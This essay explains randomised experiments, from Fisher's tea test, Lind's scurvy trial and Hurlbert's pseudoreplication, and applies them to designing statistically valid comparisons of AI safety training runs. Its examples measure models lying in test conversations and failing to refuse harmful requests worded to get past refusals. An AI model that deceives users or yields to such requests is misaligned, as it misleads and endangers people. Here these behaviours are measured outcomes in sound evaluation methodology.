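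In Fisher's best-known example, a woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. He proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so if she could taste no difference, she would have a 1-in-70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

The same reasoning works for streptomycin. If the drug made no difference, the same 18 patients would have died whatever their envelopes contained. Dealing the 107 patients at random into groups of 55 and 52 would put four or fewer of those 18 in the larger group about once in 160 deals. (This ignores Hill's separate lists for each sex and hospital, which would change the figure a little.)

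Random assignment also makes the arms alike on average, including in ways nobody has noticed. Suppose four of Lind's twelve men had joined the ship with good reserves of vitamin C. Lind could not have known to spread them evenly between the remedies. If he had drawn lots, the average number of these men in each pair would have been two-thirds. Of the 66 possible citrus pairs, 28 would have included none of the four, 32 would have included one and 6 would have included two. A single draw can therefore easily be uneven, but it is no more likely to give these men the fruit than the vinegar.

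Hill knew Fisher's work but made little use of it. Matthews (2026, part 2) argues that Hill never properly understood it. Hill himself said that talk of randomisation might have scared doctors off. In a 1982 letter quoted by Matthews (2026, part 3), he wrote that he had "deliberately turned [his] back on Fisher's methods" because they would have been fatal in clinical medicine. Either way, Hill's envelopes provided the random assignment that Fisher's test needed, although he had introduced them to stop doctors from influencing which patients got which treatment.

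### Lind's twelve men again

Suppose Lind had assigned the six treatments to the twelve men by drawing lots. Each of the 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 possible pairs would have been equally likely to get the fruit. Suppose also that the treatments made no difference, so that each man would have recovered just as well on any of them. The same two men would then have recovered best however the lots fell, and the probability that they were the pair given fruit would be 1/66, or about 1.5%.

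That figure is right for someone who had picked out citrus before the trial. But if the cider pair had recovered best, Lind would presumably have recommended cider. Someone who would have accepted any of the six remedies should instead use the probability that the two best recoveries fall in the same pair, which is 6 × 1/66 = 1/11, or about 9%. (The man who recovered best has eleven possible partners, and only one of them is the man who recovered second best.) Researchers often require a probability below 5% before they call a result statistically significant, so this result would not qualify.

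Both figures depend on random allocation, because they count the possible allocations and treat them all as equally likely. Lind chose which men got each treatment, so the allocations were not equally likely. If he had given the fruit to the two men who looked strongest, they might well have recovered best even if the fruit was useless. The probability of that result would have been far higher than 1/66, and nobody could say how much higher without knowing how Lind chose.

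We know that Lind gave sea water to two of the worst patients. Those two were never candidates for the fruit, so it is safer to leave them out of the calculation. That leaves ten men, five remedies and 45 possible pairs. The probability that the two best recoveries are both in the citrus pair rises to 1/45, or 2.2%, and the probability that they are both in the same pair, whichever remedy it received, rises to 1/9, or 11%. These figures still assume that Lind drew lots for the other ten, and there is no evidence that he did.

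The arithmetic also uses only the order in which the men recovered. It leaves out the fact that one of them was fit for duty in six days, which does not happen to men with scurvy who live on gruel and boiled biscuit. His quick recovery is a much better reason to believe Lind's result than any of the probabilities above. Matthews writes that Fisher's theory allows robust conclusions even from very small trials. The probabilities are valid for twelve men, but with two men in each arm they cannot provide very strong evidence.

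### Grouping before drawing lots

An experimenter who draws lots can still use what he knows about his subjects by blocking, which means grouping similar units and then assigning treatments at random within each group. Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, shows why farmers need this. In 1910 two researchers at Rothamsted chose an acre of wheat because it looked uniform, and harvested it in 500 small plots. The yield ranged from about 27 to about 37 bushels an acre, even after they had smoothed out very local variation. Because neighbouring plots tended to be alike, Fisher's solution was to divide the land into small blocks and put each treatment once in every block, in random order. Differences between the blocks then cannot affect the comparison, and the random order keeps differences within them from systematically favouring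 any treatment.

Lind could have divided his men into the six sickest and the six mildest cases and drawn lots within each group. Each remedy would then have gone to one sicker man and one milder one, so no remedy could have received both of the worst cases. The probabilities would also have changed. If no treatment made any difference, the man who recovered best in each group would have had a 1-in-6 chance of getting the fruit, so the probability that both got it would be 1/36. Fisher insists that the calculation must match how the experimenter actually made the assignment.

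Donald Mainland, an anatomist who learned statistics from Fisher's book, taught doctors to group patients by obvious sources of bias, such as sex, and then randomise to deal with everything else. He said that leaving out randomisation because you can't see how bias could get in is like trusting that a chemist's glassware is clean because it doesn't look dirty.

A 1930 experiment on Scottish schoolchildren shows what can go wrong when people try to improve on chance. William Sealy Gosset, a statistician who published as "Student", criticised it in 1931, and Senn (2022) reviews his critique in *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*. The organisers planned to give milk to 10,000 children in Lanarkshire for four months and compare their growth with that of 10,000 others who got none. Half of the milk was raw and half pasteurised. In each of the 67 schools, teachers chose the milk drinkers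 by ballot or from an alphabetical list. But if this seemed to give either group too many well-fed or ill-nourished children, the teachers were allowed to substitute others.

Student called this a fatal mistake. At the start, the children who were to get no milk were already ahead by about three months' growth in weight and four months' growth in height. He suspected that the teachers had unconsciously given the milk to the children who seemed to need it most. In trying to make the groups more equal, as Lind did when he chose similar cases, they made them less equal. They had far more children than Lind had sailors, but the larger numbers did not remove the bias, because teachers in school after school were presumably making the same well-meant error.

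The experiment was also blocked by school, but only for comparing milk with no milk. Every school had both milk drinkers and controls, so the organisers could have compared children within the same school. Instead they pooled the controls from all the schools, which lost much of the benefit of having controls in each one. Each school got only one kind of milk, so any comparison of raw with pasteurised milk was also a comparison of different schools, in a district that Student described as very mixed.

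Student suggested comparing raw with pasteurised milk in a much smaller experiment, with about fifty pairs of identical twins. One twin in each pair would drink raw milk and the other pasteurised, and a coin toss would decide which. Each pair would be a block of two children with the same genes and home. He expected this to give a more reliable answer than the experiment with 20,000 children.

### Is randomisation necessary?

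Student did not generally favour randomisation. In farming he preferred balanced layouts, such as two varieties of grain sown in strips in a regular order, so that each variety got a similar share of the good soil. He thought random layouts were less precise, because a random draw sometimes put one variety on most of the better land.

Fisher replied that a regular layout gives no valid way to estimate the error, because the experimenter has not drawn the layout at random from equally likely alternatives. Student thought that the usual formula would, if anything, slightly overstate the error of his strips, so his conclusions would be cautious. Barbacki and Fisher (1936) called this a back-handed compliment. If the formula overstates the error, an experimenter will dismiss real differences as chance, and may waste the whole experiment.

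Student maintained until his death in 1937 that the gain in precision outweighed the theoretical loss, and Speed thinks he was right. That seems fair for a farmer who wants to pick the better barley, but less clearly so for someone who has to convince skeptics, because they will want to know how likely it is that chance produced the result.

Student defended regular layouts and condemned the Lanarkshire teachers. These positions are consistent because his strips followed a rule he had fixed before sowing, whereas the teachers moved children after looking at them. A fixed rule can go wrong if the soil varies in the same pattern as the strips, but it does not let anyone favour a particular plot.

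Speed also notes that Fisher did not adequately answer the question of what to do when the lots produce an obviously bad arrangement. If Lind had drawn lots, his two worst patients would have had a 1 in 11 chance of ending up in the same pair. He could have prevented this by blocking. He could also have decided beforehand to redraw whenever it happened, provided he then left the forbidden allocations out of the permutation test. He could not safely have looked at each draw and redrawn until he liked the result, since that would have brought his own judgement back in.

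The philosopher John Worrall made a broader attack in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), disputing the common defence that randomisation balances unseen confounders. He argued that there may be indefinitely many confounders, and that even if each is unlikely to be badly unbalanced, it is quite likely that at least one is. A doctor looking at a single trial therefore has no guarantee that the arms were alike. Worrall did accept that randomisation stops doctors from choosing who gets which treatment, which was Hill's reason for using it.

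Worrall is right that there is no such guarantee, as the vitamin C reserves show. But Stephen Senn, in *Seven Myths of Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2013), argued that a valid test does not need perfect balance. The test depends on the combined effect of all the confounders on the result, and however many there are, that effect is limited by how much the patients' results vary. In the streptomycin trial, everything that made some patients frailer than others, known or unknown, helped to determine which of them died. The figure of 1 in 160 comes from randomly reassigning those same patients again and again, so it already allows for imbalance between the arms. Senn added that if the arms were perfectly balanced, the usual test would be wrong, because it would allow for an imbalance that wasn't there. Fisher had complained about the same overstated error in Student's strips.

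Senn thought that experimenters should account for an imbalance they can see. If one arm of a trial happens to have older patients and age affects the result, the analysis should adjust for age.

In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright were more concerned with what people conclude from trials. Randomisation makes an estimate right on average over many imaginary repetitions of the trial, but the estimate from a single small trial can still be far from the truth. To get a precise answer, an experimenter needs to know what else affects the result, in order to block on it or adjust for it. A trial also measures the effect only on the people who were in it. Even if Lind had randomised perfectly, oranges and lemons would have had no visible effect on a healthy crew a week out of port. Speed makes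 a similar criticism of Fisher's field experiments. Plots in one field in one year often differ much less than the same field does from year to year, so a farmer can have a precise answer about last summer and still not know what to sow next spring.

These are good reasons not to read too much into a randomised trial, but they don't make a matched comparison better. A matched comparison is just as limited to the people in it and, unlike a randomised trial, can also be wrong on average.

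The economist Maximilian Kasy went further in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize, and What They Could Do Instead* (2016). Kasy argued that if experimenters can use what they know about the subjects to estimate the expected error of each possible assignment, they should choose the assignment with the smallest. If they choose at random instead, their expected error is the average over all the assignments, which can't be smaller than the smallest one.

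The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the experimenter has a good idea of what affects the result. Lind would have balanced his pairs on the factors he thought mattered, such as digestion and exposure to damp, and not on vitamin C. A reader with a different theory of scurvy would have had no reason to accept his choice as the best, and with only one possible assignment, Lind could not have answered him with Fisher's permutation test. An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by listing many assignments that are well balanced on what he knows and drawing one by lot. He gives up a little of the precision that Kasy wants, but he can still run Fisher's test by comparing his result with what the other assignments on the list would have shown.

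## What takes the place of the patient when the subjects are copies of a model?

Each of Lind's sailors could take only one remedy. If a man ate oranges and got better, Lind could not go back to 20 May and give him vinegar instead. Researchers with a saved checkpoint can do almost exactly that. They train one copy with one method and a second copy with another, and keep the original so they can try a third later. This solves Lind's problem of finding patients who are alike, but it does not remove chance, because two identical copies can turn out differently even after the same training.

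### Two outcomes for one subject

Statisticians describe each sailor as having two potential outcomes, one if he takes the fruit and another if he takes the vinegar. The effect of the fruit on him, compared with vinegar, is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same man, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

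Holland describes two ways around this problem. The statistical way is to give some people one remedy and some the other, then compare the average results. If chance decides who gets which, this estimates the average effect, though not the effect on any particular person. The other way, common in laboratories, is to assume that conditions stay the same or that the subjects are alike. A person who flicks a light switch on and off assumes that the room is the same each time. A chemist may assume that two samples would react the same way. Lind could not test two remedies on one man, because a fortnight on vinegar would leave him sicker and a week on oranges might cure him. So he relied on his patients being similar, which careful selection can make plausible but cannot prove.

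Two copies of a checkpoint are identical to the last digit, so nobody has to assume that they start out alike. They match even in ways that nobody has thought to measure, so any hidden counterpart of the sailors' vitamin C reserves is the same in both. Random assignment would make the arms alike only on average. Copies are also easy to keep from interfering with each other. Interference occurs when the treatment of one unit changes the result of another, as it would have if two men in the fore-hold had shared an orange. Training one copy of a model does not change the parameters of the other.

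If training were predictable, one run per arm would be enough to find the effect on that checkpoint. But chance affects every run, and using the same seed in both arms removes only some of it. The seed can make both runs start with, say, dialogue number 4,217, but that is an honesty dialogue in one arm and an ordinary one in the other, and from then on the two models differ. Chang and colleagues point out that a seed also doesn't control the hardware and software, so they repeated some pretraining runs on their own machines from bit-identical starting parameters. Even if a laboratory could repeat a run perfectly, it would learn the effect of its method with only one particular shuffle of the data, which it is unlikely to use for its next model.

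So for each treatment, a checkpoint has a whole range of possible outcomes. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) treats a run as a single random draw from a recipe, which fixes the base model, data, procedure, settings and software and lists what may vary by chance. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of changing a recipe as a difference between two averages:

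effect = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe, a is the change to it, ∅ means no change, y is the result, and E is the average over everything left to chance. König and colleagues count the seeds as part of the recipe, so their average covers only variation that nobody can control. Averaging over seeds too, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* does, is more useful for comparing safety methods. In the invented honesty dialogues example, one model lied in 15% of conversations and the other in 25%. Each figure is a single draw, so the laboratory still doesn't know the difference between the two averages, which is what it wants.

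### Which level is the patient?

A test result for a trained model comes at the end of several steps, and chance can enter at most of them.

| Level | What it is | What chance decides | Nearest thing in Lind's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Produces a base model | Starting parameters and order of the text | A man's life before the trial, including his vitamin C reserves |
| Post-training run | Turns a copy of the base model into one finished model | Order of the examples; in reinforcement learning, also the outputs the model learns from | One patient taking one remedy |
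| Checkpoint | A saved copy from some point in a run | Nothing new | The patient's condition on one day |
| Prompt | One test question or situation | Which prompts the evaluators happen to use | One symptom that Lind examines |
| Sampled answer | One reply, which may differ if the evaluators ask again | Which words the model happens to produce | One look at that symptom |

The unit that corresponds to the patient is whatever receives its treatment separately. Most safety methods act during post-training, so the unit is usually the post-training run. If the treatment is filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text, the unit is the pretraining run, and all the finished models that come from it count as one unit. If the treatment is an instruction that the developer adds to only some conversations, a single conversation can be the unit.

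### Ten thousand answers from one model

Suppose a laboratory trains one model on the honesty dialogues and another on the ordinary dialogues, starting from the same checkpoint. It runs 10,000 test conversations with each and counts 2,200 lies from the first and 2,600 from the second. If it treats the 20,000 conversations as independent observations, the difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The difference is then more than six times its standard error, which looks far too large to be due to chance.

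But suppose the honesty dialogues do nothing. Models trained either way lie in 25% of conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs. Two runs will then typically differ by about 4 points (3 × √2 = 4.2), so the laboratory has found nothing unusual. Its calculation correctly shows that these two models differ, but not that the dialogues are the reason, because two models trained on the same dialogues would probably have differed by about as much.

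Testing each model on more conversations makes this mistake more likely. The figures in the table are for a laboratory that treats every conversation as independent and reports an effect whenever the usual test gives a p-value below 0.05.

| Conversations per model | Chance of announcing an effect that does not exist |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
| 400 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% |

A valid test would give 5% in every row. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert (1984) named this error pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. It means treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units when testing for the effect of a treatment. In his example, an ecologist sprays one half of a field with a herbicide that is harmless to beetles. One half of the field has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50. With three samples from each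 half, the ecologist would wrongly find an effect of the herbicide 6% of the time. With 30 samples from each half the figure is 16%, and it approaches 100% as the samples increase, because the two halves differ even without the herbicide. If the ecologist instead divides the field into small plots and sprays a random selection of them, the figure stays at 5% however many plots there are.

Hurlbert looked at 176 ecological experiments and found this error in 48% of those that used statistical tests. Even Fisher made it in 1923, when he analysed a potato experiment in which one half of the field had farmyard manure and the other half had none. He tested for an effect of the manure as if it had been assigned to each plot separately. His 1925 textbook used only the data from the manured half and did not mention the other half.

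Computer scientists face the same problem. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes a simulated network that handles many data packets in one run as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It advises researchers to reduce each run to one number, such as its average, and do their statistics on those numbers. The laboratory with the honesty dialogues would then have only two numbers, 22% and 26%, and couldn't tell from them how much two runs of the same kind would differ.

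The 10,000 conversations measure each model's lying rate precisely. A company choosing between these two finished models needs to know which of them lies less, not whether the honesty dialogues are the reason, so it can treat the conversations as its units. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) estimates differences between checkpoints in this way. Its margin of error covers chance variation in the sampled answers, with the prompts and the scoring held fixed. That suits someone choosing a checkpoint, but it leaves out chance variation in training, so it is not the margin of error of a training method.

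Starting from identical copies does not make one model per arm enough. Hurlbert met almost the same argument from marine biologists who studied pollution by enclosing columns of seawater in plastic bags, each holding up to 1,700 cubic metres. Because the bags started out very similar, the biologists reasoned that differences among them could not account for later results. Hurlbert replied that using one unit per arm is valid only if the units are identical at the start and would have stayed identical without the treatment. Ecologists had watched aquariums that were set up in the same way drift apart. Copies of a checkpoint, unlike bags of seawater, are exactly identical at the start, but they fail the second condition as soon as training begins.

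Schank and Koehnle object to Hurlbert's rule in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, complaining that it became a doctrine for accepting or rejecting papers but received very little critical analysis. Hurlbert himself was less rigid. He praised experiments in which researchers fertilised whole lakes or cleared a forest without repeating the treatment, because the effects were obvious and the researchers mostly didn't use statistical tests. In a later reply to critics, he added that valid tests exist for some kinds of unrepeated experiment. Lind's citrus result was dramatic enough to be convincing without repetition, but a drop in lying from 26% to 22% is too small for that.

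### Saved checkpoints and pooled answers

A laboratory with one run per arm cannot get more units by counting several checkpoints from each run separately, because a run that has drifted towards lying by step 5,000 will probably still lean that way at step 6,000. The ecologists Hurlbert criticised made the same mistake when they counted samples taken from one pond on different dates as separate ponds.

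Marosi and Antal (2026) choose the unit properly in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models without the lessons for one skill, such as how to reply to check in chess. They then restarted training from saved checkpoints with the lessons restored, and measured how much data each model needed to acquire the skill. In their statistics section, they define the unit as a training run from one initialisation seed. Checkpoints of that run, and any further training from them, count as repeated measurements of it. Their main analysis covers 312 restarts from only 27 original runs. They therefore give each original run its own baseline, so that a run which happens to learn quickly is not counted as a dozen independent successes.

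A laboratory can also train enough models and then lose the benefit by pooling their conversations. Suppose it trains three models per arm and tests each on 400 conversations. The honesty-trained models lie in 15%, 19% and 22% of them, and the control models in 20%, 24% and 25%. If the laboratory pools the conversations, it has 224 lies in 1,200 against 276 in 1,200, and the usual test gives a p-value below 1%. If it treats each model as one unit, there are 20 ways to split the six models into two groups of three. Four of those splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction, so the p-value is 4/20, or 20%.

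Pooling also gives more weight to units with more data. In an invented example of Hurlbert's, an ecologist tests whether foxes change the proportion of males among voles, using two plots with foxes and two without. Males make up 63% and 56% of the catch in one pair of plots, and 60% and 43% in the other. But 227 of the 303 voles come from the plot with 43%. Pooling the voles within each pair gives 61% against 44%, a statistically significant difference. Averaging the plots gives 59.5% against 51.5%, which, with only two plots on each side, is little or no evidence that foxes have an effect.

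### How much each level contributes

Suppose an arm uses B base models, gives each of them P separate post-training runs, and tests every finished model with n answers. If chance acts independently at each level, the variance of the arm's average result is:

variance = (base variance)/B + (post-training variance)/(BP) + (answer variance)/(BPn)

Each term is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) at one level divided by the number of separate draws at that level, which is B for base models, BP for post-training runs and BPn for answers. More answers per run reduce only the last term, and more post-training runs per base model reduce the last two, so reducing all three requires more base models.

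In the invented example, the standard deviation is 4 points between base models and 3 points between post-training runs on one base. A single answer is either a lie or not, so at a lying rate of 25% its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, or 1,875 in squared percentage points.

| Design of one arm | Base term | Post-training term | Answer term | Standard deviation of the arm's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
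| 1 base, 1 run, 400 answers | 16 | 9 | 4.7 | 5.4 points |
| 1 base, 1 run, 10,000 answers | 16 | 9 | 0.2 | 5.0 points |
| 1 base, 5 runs, 400 answers each | 16 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 4.3 points |
| 5 bases, 1 run each, 400 answers each | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 points |

Going from 400 answers to 10,000 barely helps, because the answer term was already small. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, make the same point with a simpler formula that includes only runs and test items. A larger test set reduces the noise from the items, but only more training runs can reduce the noise that remains. They also show that researchers don't need to separate the two sources of noise to get a valid margin of error, because the spread among the scores of repeated runs already includes the noise from the test items.

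None of this helps a laboratory with only one run per arm, because it has no spread to measure. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) shows how inaccurate a substitute for that measurement can be. The researchers trained small language models in 16 configurations, each with a different combination of ingredients. With one run of each, they could estimate the noise only by assuming that most of the ingredients had no effect, which gave a standard error of 0.0102 for the effect of an ingredient (in the units they used for prediction error). They then repeated the runs and measured the noise directly. Their figures imply that the standard error with one run of each was actually about 0.0018, less than a fifth of the first estimate.

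The formula treats every answer as a reply to a fresh prompt, but evaluators usually put the same prompts to every model. If a prompt makes every model more likely to lie, it raises the rate of lying in both arms, and its effect cancels out of the difference between them. Knopov and Shvai point out that the result then applies only to that particular test set. If honesty training works well on questions about refunds and badly on questions about delivery dates, a test set made up mostly of refund questions will overstate its benefit, and extra training runs will not correct this. Individual runs can also have their own weak spots. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that play on small grid maps, therefore estimates four sources of variation separately: some runs are better overall, some maps are harder for every run, some runs do better on particular maps than other runs do, and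 the same model can get different results on the same map.

### Starting both arms from the same base

In the table above, the largest term for a single base comes from the base model itself. A laboratory can remove it from the comparison by starting both arms from the same base. The result of one run in each arm is then:

honesty arm = general average + base + effect + run + answers

control arm = general average + base + run′ + answers′

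"Base" is the amount by which models built on this base lie more or less than average. "Run" and "answers" are the contributions of chance, which differ between the arms. When the laboratory subtracts the second line from the first, the general average and the base cancel, leaving the effect plus the differences in run and answers.

Suppose each arm has five runs from a single base, with 400 answers per run. The difference between the arms has a standard deviation of 6.1 points if the arms use different bases and 2.3 points if they share one, with no extra training. Hurlbert gives a similar rule for aquariums. If all the tanks in one arm share a heater and all the tanks in the other arm share a different heater, one breakdown can look like an effect of the treatment. Giving every tank its own heater or connecting all the tanks in both arms to the same heater solves this.

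This is blocking, with each base model as a block. It resembles Student's plan to compare two kinds of milk on identical twins. Chang and colleagues call two models "MZ twins" (monozygotic, or identical, twins) if they share a pretraining run but have different post-training seeds.

### When the treatment works differently on different bases

The base model's influence cancels completely only if the treatment has the same effect on every base model. Holland calls this the assumption of constant effect. If honesty training cuts lying by 10 points on one base model and raises it by 2 on another, the average effect is a 4-point reduction, which is wrong for both. Holland warns that even a carefully estimated average effect may be irrelevant to the case someone cares about.

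The study by Marosi and Antal contains a striking example. They took a language model of 7 billion parameters that had never received lessons on the capitals of countries. Starting from the same checkpoints, they taught some copies the true capitals and others a scrambled list in which each country had the wrong one. From the last checkpoint, the scrambled list needed 12.3 times as much data as the true one. From a checkpoint about two-thirds of the way through training, it needed only 3.9 times as much. Both comparisons are perfectly matched at the start, and both come from the same pretraining run, yet they give very different answers because the starting models had learned different amounts about the world. (Each figure relies on one run per list, so chance could account for part of the gap.)

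König and colleagues report that conclusions about which training data works best can reverse when other settings change. They add that pooling results from several model families improves precision but averages over such differences, so the pooled figure may not fit the model a developer wants to improve.

If the effect does vary between bases, the variance of the difference between two arms that share their bases has a term of its own for this:

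variance of difference = (variance of the effect between bases)/B + 2 × (post-training variance)/(BP) + 2 × (answer variance)/(BPn)

Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 5 points between bases, and the laboratory can do five post-training runs per arm. If it does them all on one base, its estimate of the effect on that base has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. As an estimate of the average effect across bases, the same result has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and more runs on that base can never bring this below 5. With one run per arm on each of five bases, it falls to 3.2 points. A developer who will release a model built on one particular base should therefore do all the runs on that base, while researchers who want to recommend the method to other laboratories need several bases.

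If the laboratory spreads its runs out so that each base gets only one run per arm, it cannot tell a base on which the method fails from a base on which one run went badly. In the example, the effects on the two bases were −10 and +2 points, a gap of 12 points. With one run per arm and 400 answers from each model, the standard deviation of the gap from chance alone is 7.4 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 12. With five runs per arm on both bases, the standard deviation falls to 3.3 points, and the same gap would be good evidence that the method works on one base and not on the other.

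## How much do identically trained models differ, and how many runs does a comparison need?

The calculations so far have used invented standard deviations of 4 points between base models and 3 points between post-training runs. Several groups have measured the real variation. It is tiny for some results, but for others it is larger than the effect of any training method the researchers tried.

### 150 models trained to refuse

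The largest of these measurements is about safety training. Chang and colleagues had 150 models, six for each of the 25 collections of pretraining text, and gave them all the same training in refusing harmful requests. They then gave every model 3,212 harmful requests worded to get around a refusal, 20 times each, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse each one. This gave each model a profile of 3,212 failure rates. They calculated how closely the models' profiles correlate, after correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per request.

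| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same text and the same pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same text, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Two models built on the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same requests. A model from a second pretraining run on the same text has noticeably different weak spots, so a list of one model's weak spots partly reflects its particular pretraining run. Changing the text as well makes little further difference. This order of similarity holds for all 25 collections. When a request got past one model at least nine times in ten, it got past another model built on the same pretraining run as reliably in 75% of cases, but a model from a different run on the same text in only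 61%.

A model's overall failure rate depends more on the text it was trained on. Of the variance in this rate, 49% lies between collections of text, 32% between base models trained on the same text, and 19% between post-training seeds. These shares are rough; the 95% interval for the first runs from 12% to 70%. A researcher who compares two collections using one model from each will therefore often rank them wrongly. Such comparisons reversed the order given by the averages of all six models 23.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. As an estimate of its collection's average, a single model's failure rate has a standard error of 3.44 points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the averages themselves. Using three base models per collection reduces the standard error to 1.99 points.

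A laboratory comparing safety methods has an advantage, because it can start both arms from the same base model. If the variance behind the 3.44 points divides in the same 32 to 19 ratio, the base model contributes a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and the post-training seed about 2.1. Sharing a base model removes its contribution, but the comparison then measures the effect on that base model only.

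These proportions may not carry over to other measures. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT, an older language model, in which a new fine-tuning seed changed the models' answers more than a new pretraining seed did.

### Why the same seed does not give the same model

The second row of the table comes from repeating one pretraining run twice, with the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order. The resulting models should have behaved like twins, but their average correlation was 0.844, compared with 0.985 for twins and 0.814 for different seeds on that same collection of text. They were therefore much closer to runs with different seeds.

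The cause is probably rounding. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and rounding then makes the totals differ very slightly. In short test runs from one seed, Chang and colleagues found that nearly every block of parameters differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. By the end of a full run of 69,369 steps, the first repeat was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed.

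In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) show how such small differences grow. They removed all randomness from the training of small image classifiers, made two copies of a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then blended the two trained networks' parameters in varying proportions. If the blends perform much worse than either network, the two have settled on different solutions. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to cause this, but the same change made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect.

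Pretrained models are orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, which is reassuring for post-training. But they still diverge if the change is large enough. Kwok and colleagues also found that longer pretraining made models less stable on some language tasks.

This limits what a laboratory gains by using the same seed in both arms. It hopes that a seed which happens to produce a bad run will do so in both, so that the bad luck cancels out of the difference. But the arms have different training data from the first step, which is a much bigger change than one weight. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs that share a seed, and σ is the standard deviation between runs in one arm, then:

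variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 the shared seed halves the variance, and with ρ = 0 it does nothing.

When the data are the same, fixing the post-training seeds removes much of the variation between runs. Chang and colleagues repeated one post-training run with identical seeds, and its refusal rates stayed within 1.6 points of the original on seven sets of prompts. Changing only the seed of the last post-training stage moved the rates by up to 2.8 points on the steadiest set and 7.6 on the least steady. These results don't show how much of the similarity remains when one arm gets honesty dialogues and the other gets ordinary ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends finding out with a pilot of perhaps ten seeds, by taking the difference between the arms for each seed and calculating the standard deviation of those differences. Until a laboratory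 has done this, it should plan as if ρ were zero.

### When the seed matters more than the method

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks trying to raise the models' scores on questions about mathematics, common sense and logic, and built five more training datasets, none of which helped. They measured how much their runs varied only after this, by training one model with about 36 billion parameters three times and changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

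That range of 7.7 points is larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had written down. A test of this size has a margin of error of about 3.4 points from the choice of questions. Researchers usually report this margin, which leaves out the larger variation between training runs.

The same three runs were very consistent in two other respects. All of them reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. But they missed the requested format in 10%, 41% and 3% of their answers. A laboratory therefore needs to know how much the particular result it cares about varies between runs, because consistency on one test is weak evidence of consistency on another.

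The variation also depends on the training method. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares three methods, with three seeds each. One method's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.1 points on four tasks. On a fifth, its scores ran from 68.4% to 83.2%, a standard deviation of 7.4 points, while the other two methods stayed within 1.6 points. If one arm of a comparison varies this much more than the other, a laboratory cannot estimate the noise from the steadier arm alone.

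The nearest equivalent for safety is a study of how fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two general question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They gave the models 440 unsafe instructions and measured the share that each model carried out. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model carried out 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

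Some of that 9-point gap comes from chance in the answers, but with 440 independent answers and a rate near 77%, five measurements of one model would typically span less than 5 points. The gap is the widest that Fraser and colleagues saw across all their models, data and training lengths, so the usual spread was smaller.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination tested. One run would have been enough to show that, but not to compare two remedies, because the rate might have fallen from 82% to 73% through variation between runs, even if the remedy had no effect.

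### How many runs each arm needs

Suppose a laboratory trains n models in each of two arms, and results within each arm have a standard deviation of σ. Each arm's average then has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

If the treatment does nothing, the measured difference will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so the laboratory reports an effect only when the difference exceeds that threshold. A treatment with a true effect of Δ will produce measured differences scattered around Δ, and the laboratory will miss the effect whenever the difference falls below the threshold.

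The probability of detecting an effect of a given size, if it exists, is called power. To have 90% power, the laboratory needs Δ to be 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed measurement falls more than 1.28 standard errors below its average 10% of the time. So Δ must be at least (1.96 + 1.28) × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

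For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28. The square makes small effects expensive, since half the effect needs four times the runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their own results. Their three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The formula gives about 11 runs per arm for their largest single comparison, a difference of 6.3 points, and 40 per arm for a difference of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources to do either number of runs.

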